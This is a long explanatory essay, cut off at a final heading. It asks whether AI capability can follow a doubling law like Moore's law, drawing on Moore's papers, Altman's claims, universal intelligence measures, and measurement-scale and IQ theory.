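# Can machine intelligence follow a doubling law like Moore's law?

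## What Moore's law says and what has been claimed for machine intelligence

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a roughly constant interval, which has been about two years for most of its history. It is named after Gordon Moore, an engineer who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, and it describes an industry trend rather than a law of physics. Since 2023, people in the AI industry, most prominently OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, have proposed a similar law for machine intelligence. Critics answer that intelligence has no unit, so there is no quantity to double. Much of the proposals' appeal comes from the comparison with chips, and judging that comparison requires understanding what Moore counted.

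### What Moore counted

In 1965 Moore directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, a company that made integrated circuits, which are complete electronic circuits printed on a piece of silicon. Moore's *1995 SPIE Speech* defines a component as a transistor, resistor, diode or capacitor in such a circuit. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) asked how many components a chip should carry to make each one cost as little as possible, rather than simply counting the components on the largest chip anyone could build.

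Adding components to a small chip lowers the cost per component, because the silicon and the package cost about the same however many it holds. But larger circuits are more likely to fail in manufacture, so past some point the cost per component rises again. In 1965, Moore estimated that this cost was lowest at 50 components per circuit. He expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970 and reported that it had been roughly doubling every year. Ten more years at that rate would bring it to 65,000.

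Moore extrapolated a long way from very few data points. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *The End of Moore's Law*, finds only four real ones on Moore's graph: 8, 16, 32 and 64 components for the years 1962 to 1965. A fifth, for 1959, represents a single component, from before integrated circuits existed. The forecast held up anyway, and the Caltech professor Carver Mead first called it a law in the early 1970s, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law*.

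Growth of this kind follows the formula

*y* = *y*₀ · 2^(*t*/*T*)

where *y*₀ is the starting value, *t* the time since the start and *T* the doubling time. Take the 64 components of 1965 and a doubling time of one year. After ten years *t*/*T* is 10, and 64 · 2¹⁰ comes to 65,536, which is Moore's 65,000. With a doubling time of two years the same decade holds only five doublings, and the answer is 2,048.

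Taking base-2 logarithms of both sides of the formula gives log₂ *y* = log₂ *y*₀ + *t*/*T*, which is a straight line in *t* with slope 1/*T*. A quantity with a constant doubling time therefore plots as a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step upward is a doubling. A bend in the line means the doubling time has changed. Moore drew his 1965 graph on this kind of axis.

Growth in chip complexity did slow, as Moore predicted in 1975. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, he separated the growth since 1959 into its causes. Complexity had risen about 65,000-fold in sixteen years. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for a factor of about 32, which together make 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", mostly filling the silicon with working components instead of wiring and insulation. He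 expected cleverness to add at most another factor of four. The other two sources could continue as before, so growth might slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. As a rough check, the factor of 640 from larger chips and finer lines is a little over nine doublings in sixteen years, or one about every 1.7 years.

Popular accounts often give the doubling time as eighteen months, a figure that appears in neither paper. Mollick (2006) finds it curious that the law is known as the one stable measure in a changing industry despite this history of revision.

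Brooks argues that the shrinking could go on for so long because a digital circuit only has to tell yes from no. If a pile of sand on a table means yes, half the pile can mean yes just as well, and the halving can continue down to a single grain. Moore warned in 1965 that circuits that depend on parts that store energy would gain much less, because those parts need volume. Expectations also helped keep the shrinking going. Makers of memory chips knew from Moore's law when their customers would expect the next memory size, and they planned their factories to meet the date. Brooks now considers the shrinking over, after about fifty years, because circuits have reached the equivalent of the single grain.

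Moore's law tracks the number of components on a chip, and measuring that requires few assumptions, which matters for the comparison with intelligence. Two engineers who disagree about what a chip is for, or whether it is any good, will still count the same number of components, and neither needs a theory of computation to do it. Zero means no components, and 128 components are twice as many as 64. Moore also never claimed that a chip with twice the components was twice as useful, which is much harder to establish.

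### How developers make and test AI models

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. A training procedure adjusts these numbers using data, rather than a programmer setting them by hand. The models behind products such as ChatGPT are mostly language models, which take in and produce text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Companies usually charge for using a model by the token.

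Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of text to predict each token from the ones before it. It then predicts text well but is still an awkward assistant. In post-training, developers make it usable by training it further on examples of good answers and by applying reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Like components on a chip, operations can be counted without a theory of what they are for, and their number has followed a doubling law. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the training compute of frontier models, the most capable of their day, doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024. Compute is an input, however. To measure how well a model performs, researchers use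 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark might consist of a few hundred mathematics problems with known answers, scored by the share the model solves correctly. Since every model faces the same tasks, anyone can compare the results.

### Altman's two statements

On 26 February 2023 Altman wrote on social media that a new version of Moore's law, in which the amount of intelligence in the universe doubles every eighteen months, might start soon. LDCloud's *The father of ChatGPT proposed a new Moore's Law* (2023) collected the first replies, which were critical. The computer scientist Grady Booch asked what Altman was talking about. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, suggested that hype, not intelligence, was doubling every eighteen months. A scientist at Meta, whom LDCloud does not name, asked what "intelligence" referred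 to and thought the statement too vague to take seriously.

The Meta scientist had a point, because the "amount of intelligence in the universe" could mean either the ability of the most capable system or a total over all systems. Under the second meaning, a company that runs twice as many copies of the same model has doubled its contribution without making any copy more capable. Altman gave no measure for either. LDCloud suggested computing power, academic publications, patents and data storage, which can be counted but are not themselves intelligence.

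Altman's essay *Three Observations*, from February 2025, is more specific, and it contains two claims that are easy to run together.

One is about ability. Altman wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", the resources being mainly compute and data. The basis for this is the record of scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from the resources used in its training. As a formula, the claim is *I* = *k* · log *R*, where *I* is intelligence, *R* is resources and *k* is a constant. If *R* grows tenfold every year, log *R* rises by a fixed amount each year, and so does *I*. Exponential growth in resources therefore produces only linear growth in intelligence. For *I* to double, *R* would have to be squared. A developer who had used a trillion units of resources would need a trillion trillion. The formula is not a doubling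 law for intelligence, and Altman does not treat it as one. In the essay's third observation, he claims that the economic value of "linearly increasing intelligence" grows super-exponentially, but he offers no measurement of it.

The other claim is that the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months, which Altman compared with Moore's law at "2x every 18 months". This does have the form of a doubling law, but with the price halving: *p* = *p*₀ · 2^(−*t*/*T*), where the halving time *T* is about 3.6 months. The amount of AI of a fixed quality that a dollar buys doubles in the same time. Altman's example is the price per token of two OpenAI models, which fell about 150-fold from GPT-4 in early 2023 to GPT-4o in mid-2024. Over eighteen months, that is nearly thirtyfold a year, much faster than the tenfold rate it is meant to illustrate. Two prices from one company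 are not enough to establish a trend, so the claim needs support from a wider record of prices.

The price claim is testable because it holds ability fixed. To test it, one has to judge when a cheap new model is as good as an expensive old one, but not how much more intelligent one model is than another. Even the 2023 post makes some sense if it is read as a claim about supply. If a given level of ability keeps getting cheaper and people use more of it, the world contains more of it, much as it contains more electric light than it did a century ago. That growth in supply would not show how capable the best model is.

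Press coverage soon lost the distinction. TechRadar's headline was *Sam Altman says AI is progressing faster than Moore's law*, although Altman had compared Moore's law with a fall in price. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* makes a similar substitution with a different measure. It starts from the finding that the difficulty of the tasks models can complete doubles every seven months, and concludes that AI systems are "becoming over three times more capable each year" and will be over 1,000 times as capable within six years. Doubling every seven months does give a yearly increase of about 3.3 times (2^(12/7)), but the increase is in task difficulty. The conclusion also assumes that a system which handles tasks twice as difficult is itself twice as capable.

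### The sceptical argument, and the case for a proxy

Sceptics deny that anyone is entitled to that assumption. The essayist Mike Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, offers no definition of intelligence and thinks the complaint against Altman can do without one: nobody has yet given good grounds for treating intelligence as something that comes in amounts. Brock recalls the psychologist Edwin Boring, who conceded in 1923 that intelligence as a measurable capacity had to begin as the capacity to do well in an intelligence test. Brock also cites the 70-odd definitions that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gathered, no two of which quite agreed. Disagreement over a definition is weak evidence by itself, because people had useful thermometers long before they agreed on what heat was. The sceptical case is stronger when one sets it out in steps:

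1. A doubling law needs one quantity, on a scale where "twice as much" has a meaning.
2. Intelligence depends on context: on the task, the surroundings and what counts as success there. So it is not one quantity.
3. Benchmarks measure narrow tasks, so their scores cannot stand in for intelligence.

Therefore no doubling law holds for machine intelligence, and there are only trends in particular measures.

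The first two premises are enough to rule out a law for intelligence itself. The premise about benchmarks is included because someone could accept that intelligence is not a single quantity and still hold that some test score tracks enough of it to be worth plotting. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues against this view using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, where its abilities fall well short of what benchmark trends project.

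The conclusion doesn't rule out steep, regular and enormously important trends in particular measures, and a sceptic can accept a tenfold yearly fall in price without giving up any premise. A proponent would also need to do more than refute the claim about context. Even if intelligence is one quantity, we might only be able to rank systems by it, not say how many times more of it one system has than another.

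The proponents' best reply is that forecasts of AI need only a good enough proxy for intelligence, without a definition of it, because a proxy was enough for chips. Hardly anybody wanted components for their own sake. People wanted fast, cheap machines with plenty of memory, and Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* shows processing speed, product prices, memory capacity and the pixels in digital cameras all improving exponentially alongside the transistor count. Computer designers could use that trend to plan a machine years ahead without a general definition of computing power.

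Proponents already use effective compute as a proxy, meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms, which get more out of each operation. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, based on three factors. Computation per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about threefold a year, mostly through many small improvements. Rising investment in hardware supplies the rest. *From AGI to ASI* calls this estimate conservative, but warns that the uncertainties in the factors compound, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

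The precedent is fair, but the chip industry had two advantages that AI forecasters lack. First, physics tied the component count to some of the things people cared about. Moore noted in 1965 that smaller dimensions let a circuit run faster for the same power per unit area. Second, engineers could measure speed and memory directly, in units for which doubling is as well defined as it is for components, so they could check whether the component count still tracked them. In AI, the link between compute and ability is a curve fitted to past models. Checking that curve requires an independent measure of ability, and sceptics deny that one exists for intelligence in general. A proponent can still use compute as a proxy by naming the particular abilities it is supposed to predict, but the resulting law will be about those abilities.

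## Whether intelligence is one quantity or depends on context

The sceptics' second premise is that intelligence depends on context and is therefore not one quantity. People mean different things by "depends on context":

- How able a system is depends on the environment it has to act in.
- What a mind achieves depends on its body, its tools and the culture around it, as well as on the brain or program.
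- "Intelligence" is a loose name for a bundle of skills that need not rise and fall together.

None of these directly establishes the premise's conclusion. The boiling point of water depends on air pressure, but it is still a well-defined quantity once someone states the pressure. So a sceptic also has to show either that no context is the right one to state, or that any choice of context leaves out too much for the result to count as intelligence.

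### Ability in an environment

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, an essay from November 2017, the AI researcher François Chollet argued against the idea that an AI able to improve itself would quickly surpass human intelligence. One of his reasons was that general intelligence does not exist, which he thought the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result, proved. In his view, an octopus is good at the problem of being an octopus, and a human at the problem of being human.

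The theorem applies to methods that search a finite set of options by trying them one at a time, without repeats. Each option has a value from a finite list, and a "problem" is any way of assigning values to the options. Averaged over all possible problems with equal weight, any two such methods perform equally well after the same number of tries, so blind guessing does as well as any other such method. A parallel result shows that, averaged over all possible patterns, no learning method is better than another at predicting cases it has not yet seen.

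For example, three coin flips can come out in eight ways. Suppose a rule predicts the third flip from the first two. Each possible pair of first flips begins two sequences, one ending in heads and the other in tails, so every rule is right on four of the eight sequences and wrong on four. "Repeat the last flip" is right on HHH and wrong on HHT, while "predict the opposite" does the reverse.

The proof works only if all eight sequences count equally. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made this assumption the centre of *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). If every sequence were equally likely, a thousand heads in a row would leave the odds on the next flip even, and no pattern would be worth noticing. In the real world, the next flip after such a run is very probably heads, and methods that expect regularities do better than methods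 that don't.

Yudkowsky then ranked some ways of predicting coin flips by how general they are. The least general always gives heads a probability of 0.73, which is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails. It starts at one half and adapts, giving about 0.67 after 150 heads and 75 tails. Within a couple of hundred flips, it predicts a coin with a 0.73 bias nearly as well as the fixed rule does, and it can handle other biases too. But on the sequence HTTHTTHTT, its probability for heads only settles towards one third, whereas a person soon sees that every third flip is heads. Solomonoff induction is more general still and can learn any pattern that a short program generates, but it is an idealised method that no real computer could carry out.

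This means the theorem can't be used as an argument about the real world, but it doesn't show that any two systems can be ranked. Yudkowsky's examples are easy to rank because each method can handle nearly everything the previous one can. Two AI models can't be ranked this way if one is better at law and the other at chemistry. Yudkowsky claimed only an informal ordering, and only "for large enough milestones".

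Chollet's later paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), grants that the tasks that matter in our universe are not a uniform sample of all possible tasks. It still argues that intelligence has a limited scope, and compares it to physical fitness. If researchers tested many people on running, swimming and basketball throws, the results would correlate, and it would make sense to speak of general fitness. But a fit person still couldn't do every physical task, such as getting about on the surface of Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow.

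Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a stated scope of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how hard it is to generalise from that practice. Skill alone does not count as intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough data. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of the public getting access to it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

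*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a discussion of Chollet's paper in dialogue form, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to this kind of efficiency. Chollet does not claim that it does, and offers his definition as one useful definition among many. More important for a doubling law, he thinks intelligence can be measured once someone has fixed the scope, which he recommends setting to the range of tasks that humans care about. He rejects a single absolute scale for all possible minds.

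### One number for every environment

The leading attempt at an absolute scale comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who had collected the 70-odd definitions of intelligence and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their paper *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns that phrase into mathematics. An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment answers each action with an observation and a reward, a number that is higher the better the agent is doing. The agent's score is

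Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) · *V*(*π*, *μ*)

where *π* is the agent, *μ* is an environment, and the sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer program could simulate. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, with rewards scaled so that the total never exceeds 1. *K*(*μ*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on some chosen reference computer. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the resulting measure of intelligence.

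Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification. Even someone who accepts it has to decide what counts as simple, and a small example shows that this choice matters a great deal.

*Universal Intelligence* illustrates its framework with a game in which an agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. Suppose there are only two environments, one with fair coins and one with coins that each land heads 90% of the time. If rewards are scaled so that winning every round is worth 1 in total, *V* is the agent's chance of winning a round. An agent that always guesses one head has a *V* of 0.5 with the fair coins and 2 · 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.18 with the biased coins. An agent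 that always guesses two heads has a *V* of 0.25 with the fair coins and 0.9² = 0.81 with the biased coins.

Suppose the shortest program for the fair game is 2 bits long and the one for the biased game is 4 bits long (real programs would be longer). The weights are then 1/4 and 1/16, and the agent that always guesses one head scores 1/4 · 0.5 + 1/16 · 0.18, or about 0.136. On a different reference computer with a 90% coin built in, the biased game could have the 2-bit program and the fair game the 4-bit one, which would swap the weights.

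| Agent | *V*, fair coins | *V*, biased coins | Υ if the fair game is simpler | Υ if the biased game is simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses one head | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.136 | 0.076 |
| Always guesses two heads | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.113 | 0.218 |

With one computer, the first agent is about 1.2 times as intelligent as the second, but with the other, the second is almost three times as intelligent as the first, even though neither agent has changed.

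Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the full measure has the same weakness in an extreme form. Hutter had earlier defined AIXI, an ideal agent that gets the highest possible Υ as long as the agent and the measure use the same reference computer. But for any version of AIXI, there is another reference computer on which it scores arbitrarily close to zero while the best agent scores close to 1. There is also a reference computer on which an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. To make AIXI fail, the proof gives almost all the weight to an environment where AIXI's first move leads to zero reward for ever and any other first move leads to full reward for ever.

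Changing the reference computer changes *K* by at most a constant, so Kolmogorov complexity is usually considered fairly safe from this problem. But here *K* is in an exponent, so a difference of only ten bits changes a weight about a thousandfold. In pure prediction, a bad choice of computer adds only a bounded number of mistakes, but an agent that acts may never recover from an early mistake.

A defender of universal intelligence can fairly object that these computers are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural. But it is hard to say what a natural computer would be. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to identify natural computers by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation had no solution. Another idea is to require that a short program can translate between the chosen computer and a standard one, but then we have to choose the standard. So the most serious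 attempt at a context-free measure of intelligence still depends on context, through the choice of computer. Hutter co-authored both the definition and the proof, so the result is hard to attribute to hostility.

### Body, tools and culture

Chollet's 2017 essay also argued that a brain achieves little by itself. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up without human company do not develop human intelligence, and most of our problem-solving ability lies outside our heads, in books, computers, mathematics and other people. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has a similar view. In a talk recorded in the workshop report *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), she listed common fallacies about AI, including the beliefs that intelligence happens only inside the brain and that one can describe it "purely",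 apart from the goals and limitations of a particular kind of agent.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, doubt that intelligence is well enough defined to compare across species on one scale. They also think it is the wrong thing to look at, because what matters for AI's effects is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and humans owe their power more to their technology than to their brains. On this view, even if some measure of intelligence doubled every year, its effect on the world would depend on everything else that power requires.

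Yudkowsky replies that the same argument would apply to chimpanzees, which also depend on their bodies and surroundings, yet humans became much more capable than chimpanzees. He also argues that a system that needs some experience may not need much of it. His example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without any record of human games. In three days it surpassed the knowledge of Go that humans had built up over centuries.

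The chimpanzee comparison is strong evidence against the idea that context makes large differences in ability impossible. The Go example is weaker evidence because Go has exact rules and an undisputed winner, so a program can generate all the experience it needs. This is much harder to do for running a company or raising a child. Yudkowsky saw no sharp line between Go and more general problems, but conceded that this was open to dispute.

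When measuring intelligence, dependence on tools is mostly a matter of record-keeping. A commenter on the forum post *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* pointed out that ChatGPT could not reliably work out what a JavaScript program would do, but could once someone let it run the program. A researcher can plot a trend without deciding whether this made the system more intelligent or just better equipped. They only need to state which tools each system had, and either keep the tools the same throughout or count them as part of the system. The resulting trend may then describe models plus tools, which is often what people care about.

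### A bundle of skills

In his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence has more than one dimension. If it had only one, we should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, but nobody has evidence of such a ranking. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but is unimpressive in other ways. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic. Because a designer cannot optimize every ability at once, Kelly expects AI to branch into many kinds of mind, none better than humans at everything.

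The appeal to trade-offs is the weak part, because they force a choice between skills only when resources are fixed. A designer who has more to spend every year can improve every skill at once, as phone makers did with cameras, screens and processors, and the resources going into AI have grown very fast. A specialist may still beat a generalist built for the same money, but both can get better.

Kelly also addressed the doubling claim, writing that only the inputs to AI were growing exponentially and that its performance was "not on a Moore's law rise". The experts he asked for evidence of exponential gains told him that there were no metrics for intelligence. The lack of metrics is a reason to say that nobody knows whether AI is getting twice as smart every three years, but it doesn't support Kelly's claim that it isn't. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, a famous believer in exponential progress,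 replied that each further level of ability takes exponentially more computation and complexity, so exponential effort adds levels at a steady rate. Altman's later formula, in which intelligence grows as the logarithm of resources, describes the same relationship.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues that if systems cannot be ranked from less to more intelligent, a curve that claims to show intelligence growing exponentially must be showing something else. In the paper's example, someone tries to create a scale by sorting mental work into types of task, giving each type a weight and combining a system's results into one score. The system might score 3.56, but another scheme, about as plausible, would give a very different figure. The coin game has the same problem, with program lengths in place of judgements of importance.

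They admit that a single score loses a great deal of information only to the extent that different abilities correlate weakly. If the abilities rose and fell together, most reasonable weightings would give similar results. Statistical analysis can test whether AI test results share a general factor, a single dimension behind much of the variation in scores.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, suggest doing without intelligence as a hidden trait and measuring generality, which they first define as a model's average performance across tasks:

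*E*(*M*) = 𝔼[*f*(*M*, *t*)], with *t* drawn from *Q*

Here *f*(*M*, *t*) is the performance of model *M* on task *t*, between 0 and 1, and *Q* is a probability distribution that sets how often each task comes up. They do not think the average is enough, because two models with the same average may fail on different tasks, one on easy ones and the other on hard ones. *Q* must still be chosen, like the weights in universal intelligence, but this approach makes the choice explicit, just as a statement about boiling points specifies the air pressure.

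### Inexact scales and broad trends

People who think intelligence has many dimensions often criticise charts that put an insect, a chimpanzee, Einstein and AI on one rising line. The forum post *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* describes an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, wrote 401 words when asked for exactly 269. The same model could write computer code and speak dozens of languages. No human has this combination of abilities, so the post concludes that no one-dimensional scale can hold both humans and AI.

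One commenter tried the same task on o3, an OpenAI model, and it got the count right. Another accepted that AI abilities are uneven but expected AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years, which would make a single line a decent summary on that timescale. The author answered that the line would still be a poor description.

Much of this disagreement comes from confusing the claim that no single scale is exact with the claim that no broad trend exists. The objections to a single scale are sound, and Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* adds that AI looks uneven partly because we use ourselves as the standard. By another standard, humans would look uneven too. But a broad trend can exist without an exact scale to measure it. Yudkowsky points out that humans have nuclear weapons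 and octopuses do not, and that this gap exists whether or not we call it a gap in intelligence.

The coin game shows how far that reply holds. Suppose a third agent tries each guess for a while and then sticks with whichever wins most often. In a long enough game, the rounds it loses while learning become negligible, and it wins about half its rounds with fair coins and 81% with biased ones. It matches the better specialist in each environment and clearly beats the other, so it scores higher overall than both on either reference computer. The same is true under any weighting that gives both games some weight, provided the game is long enough. Broad progress in AI can be real in the same way, when a new model is at least as good as an old one at practically everything.

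How much better the learner scores than the agent that always guesses one head depends on how the two games are weighted. If the fair game is the simpler one, the learner scores about 0.176, or 1.3 times as much as the other agent. If the biased game is simpler, it scores about 0.234, or 3.1 times as much, which is more than a doubling.

The second premise therefore seriously weakens the case for a doubling law for intelligence as such, because nobody can say how many times more intelligent one system is than another without first choosing the tasks and their weights. The premise is still compatible with AI improving across the board, and with a doubling law over a stated range of tasks if performance on those tasks can be measured on a scale where "twice as much" is meaningful.

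## What kind of number can double

The sceptics' first premise is that a doubling law needs a scale, like the kelvin scale, on which "twice as much" means something. A temperature of 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C, because the Celsius zero is the freezing point of water and does not mark an absence of heat. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 35.6 and 33.8 degrees, a ratio of about 1.05. The kelvin scale starts from the lowest possible temperature, so its ratios are meaningful. The two temperatures are 275.15 and 274.15 kelvins, so the warmer one is about 0.4% hotter.

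### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The usual classification of scales grew out of a dispute over whether anyone can measure a sensation. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated this for seven years without agreeing, using as its test case a loudness scale that the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens had helped devise. Stevens replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how much you can change the numbers without losing information.

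| Scale | What has a meaning | Changes that lose nothing | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Order and differences | *x*′ = *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive | Temperature in °C or °F, calendar dates |
| Ratio | Order, differences and ratios | *x*′ = *ax*, with *a* positive | Length, weight, counts, temperature in kelvins |

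Time can be measured on two of these scales. A two-hour film is twice as long as a one-hour film, but the year 2000 was not twice the year 1000, because the calendar's zero is a convention.

Stevens allowed logarithms only on ratio scales, and a doubling law is a straight line on a logarithmic axis. If a lake warms from 1°C to 2, 4 and 8°C in successive months, the readings lie on a straight line on a logarithmic axis, with a doubling time of one month. In Fahrenheit the readings are 33.8, 35.6, 39.2 and 46.4, and the line bends upwards, so the doubling depended on the position of zero on the Celsius scale. The monthly rises, however, double on both scales: they are 1, 2 and 4 degrees Celsius, or 1.8, 3.6 and 7.2 degrees Fahrenheit. A proponent who had only an interval scale for intelligence could therefore still claim that the yearly gains keep doubling, which would be remarkable, though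 weaker than a doubling law.

Stevens classed intelligence tests as ordinal scales that try to approximate interval scales. He conceded that psychologists often get fruitful results by averaging such scores, although strictly they should not. The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, go further and object to the way designers of statistical software use his categories. But this dispute over which analyses are legitimate doesn't help someone who claims a doubling, because that claim is about ratios and is meaningless if the ratios change whenever someone relabels the scale.

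### One set of facts, three growth curves

The problem is worst for an ordinal scale. Suppose a developer releases one model a year for four years, and all we know is that each model is better than the one before. Any numbers in the right order record this equally well:

| Year | Scale A | Scale B | Scale C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 75 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 87.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 93.75 |

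If *s* is the score on scale A, scale B is 2^*s* and scale C is 100 · (1 − 2^(−*s*)). Progress looks steady on A, exponential on B, and as if it is running out on C, although the four models are the same in every column. Plotting scale B is therefore not enough to show that progress is exponential, because plotting the same models on scale C would show a slowdown.

Some findings hold under any relabelling. If the fifth model only ties the fourth, all three curves go flat, and if it is worse, all three fall. So ordinal data can show that progress has stopped, but not that it is slowing.

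Even for ratio quantities, the doubling time depends on the measure chosen. If the edge of a cube doubles every three years, its volume doubles every year. Both grow exponentially, and both are fair ways to describe the cube's size, so "size" has no doubling time until someone says which measure is meant, and the same is true of "ability".

### From a score to an ability

Critics of AI trend charts complain that they lack a good vertical axis. A plotted score is an imperfect measure of what it is meant to measure, which is itself an imperfect guide to the AI capability the reader cares about.

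In sprinting, both gaps are tiny. A stopwatch measures time very accurately, and someone who runs 100 metres in half the time is roughly twice as fast. In football, a stopwatch measures sprint speed just as well, but speed is only one part of playing well, so running 10% faster doesn't make a player 10% better. We can invent tests for other parts, such as vision or ball control, but we have no reason to think that equal increases in score mean equal increases in skill.

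School tests have both problems. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 questions right has 50% more correct answers than one who gets 4, but isn't necessarily 50% better at mathematics. On an easier test of the same topics, they might have scored 9 and 8. Either test is decent evidence that the first pupil is better, because loose links are enough to rank pupils, but saying how many times better requires both links to be nearly proportional.

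A success rate can overstate or understate how useful a system is. An autopilot that makes the right move 90% of the time is about as useless as one that is right half the time, because almost all the value comes from the last fraction of a percent. A program that made major scientific breakthroughs would be valuable even if it nearly always failed. The same ten-point gain could therefore add very little value to one of these systems and a great deal to the other.

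This argument relies on our sense that the pupil is not really 50% better, which implies that we know at least a little about the sizes of gaps in ability. For example, the gap between a child learning the times tables and a doctoral student in mathematics is clearly bigger than the gap between two doctoral students. With enough consistent comparisons like this, we could build something close to an interval scale. But people disagree about whether the latest step in AI models was large or small, and they usually want to use the chart to settle that question. So I think the argument shows that nobody has a good axis for AI capability, not that one is impossible.

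### IQ and Michell's challenge

Psychologists have worked on the same problem in people for over a century. Test makers set the numbers on the IQ scale by convention. They rank people by their raw scores, fit the ranks to a bell curve, and set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15. An IQ of 115 is higher than about 84% of people's, 130 higher than about 98%, and 145 higher than about 99.9%. The steps from 100 to 115 and from 130 to 145 are equal because the test makers decided that ability follows a bell curve.

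Ratios of IQs mean even less. Someone with an IQ of 150 scores 50% above the average. If test makers had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same person would score 833, or 67% above the average. IQ can still help predict school results and job performance, because prediction doesn't require a meaningful ratio.

Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, argues in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008) that the problem is more basic than the choice of units, because psychometrics, the science of mental testing, assumes that abilities are quantities without ever having seriously tested whether they are. Being able to rank abilities isn't enough to make them quantities. Lengths are quantities because they also add up, so that a three-metre rod matches a one-metre and a two-metre rod laid end to end. Psychological theories can sometimes explain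 why one question is harder than another, but none explains what would make the ability needed for one question exactly double that needed for another.

The best reply comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate people's abilities and the difficulty of questions together. In the simplest, the Rasch model, the probability that a person answers a question correctly is

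*P* = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

where *A* is the person's ability and *D* is the difficulty of the question, both positive numbers. When *A* equals *D*, the person has an even chance. Someone with twice that ability succeeds two times in three, which is odds of 2 to 1, and someone with four times the ability has odds of 4 to 1. Here "twice the ability" has a definite meaning, and researchers can check whether the model fits real answers. Defenders of these models say that a good fit is evidence for all their assumptions, including the assumption that ability is a quantity.

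Michell thinks a good fit is weak evidence, partly because test makers routinely throw out questions that fit badly, and with enough discarding almost any model will fit. He also points to a paradox. In science, better conditions normally make measurement more precise. But if we removed every source of error, such as distraction and lucky guesses, people would always solve the questions within their ability and always fail the rest. The odds would disappear, and we could only put people and questions in order, because the apparent quantity came from the errors.

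That doesn't prove that ability is not a quantity, and Michell doesn't claim that it does. He describes a better test. If Anna is more able than Ben, order alone implies that she will do better than him on the same question, or on an easier question than his. Order doesn't determine whether she will do better on a hard question than he does on an easy one. If ability and difficulty are quantities, the results of many such comparisons must fit together in particular ways, and the actual results might not. When Michell wrote, researchers had worked out only the simplest of these checks. Embretson, a psychometrician he quotes, accepts that there is "no natural metric" for such traits but defends the models as useful. That is a reasonable defence of using them to place pupils in classes, but usefulness isn't enough to support a doubling law.

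### Ratings that do have ratios

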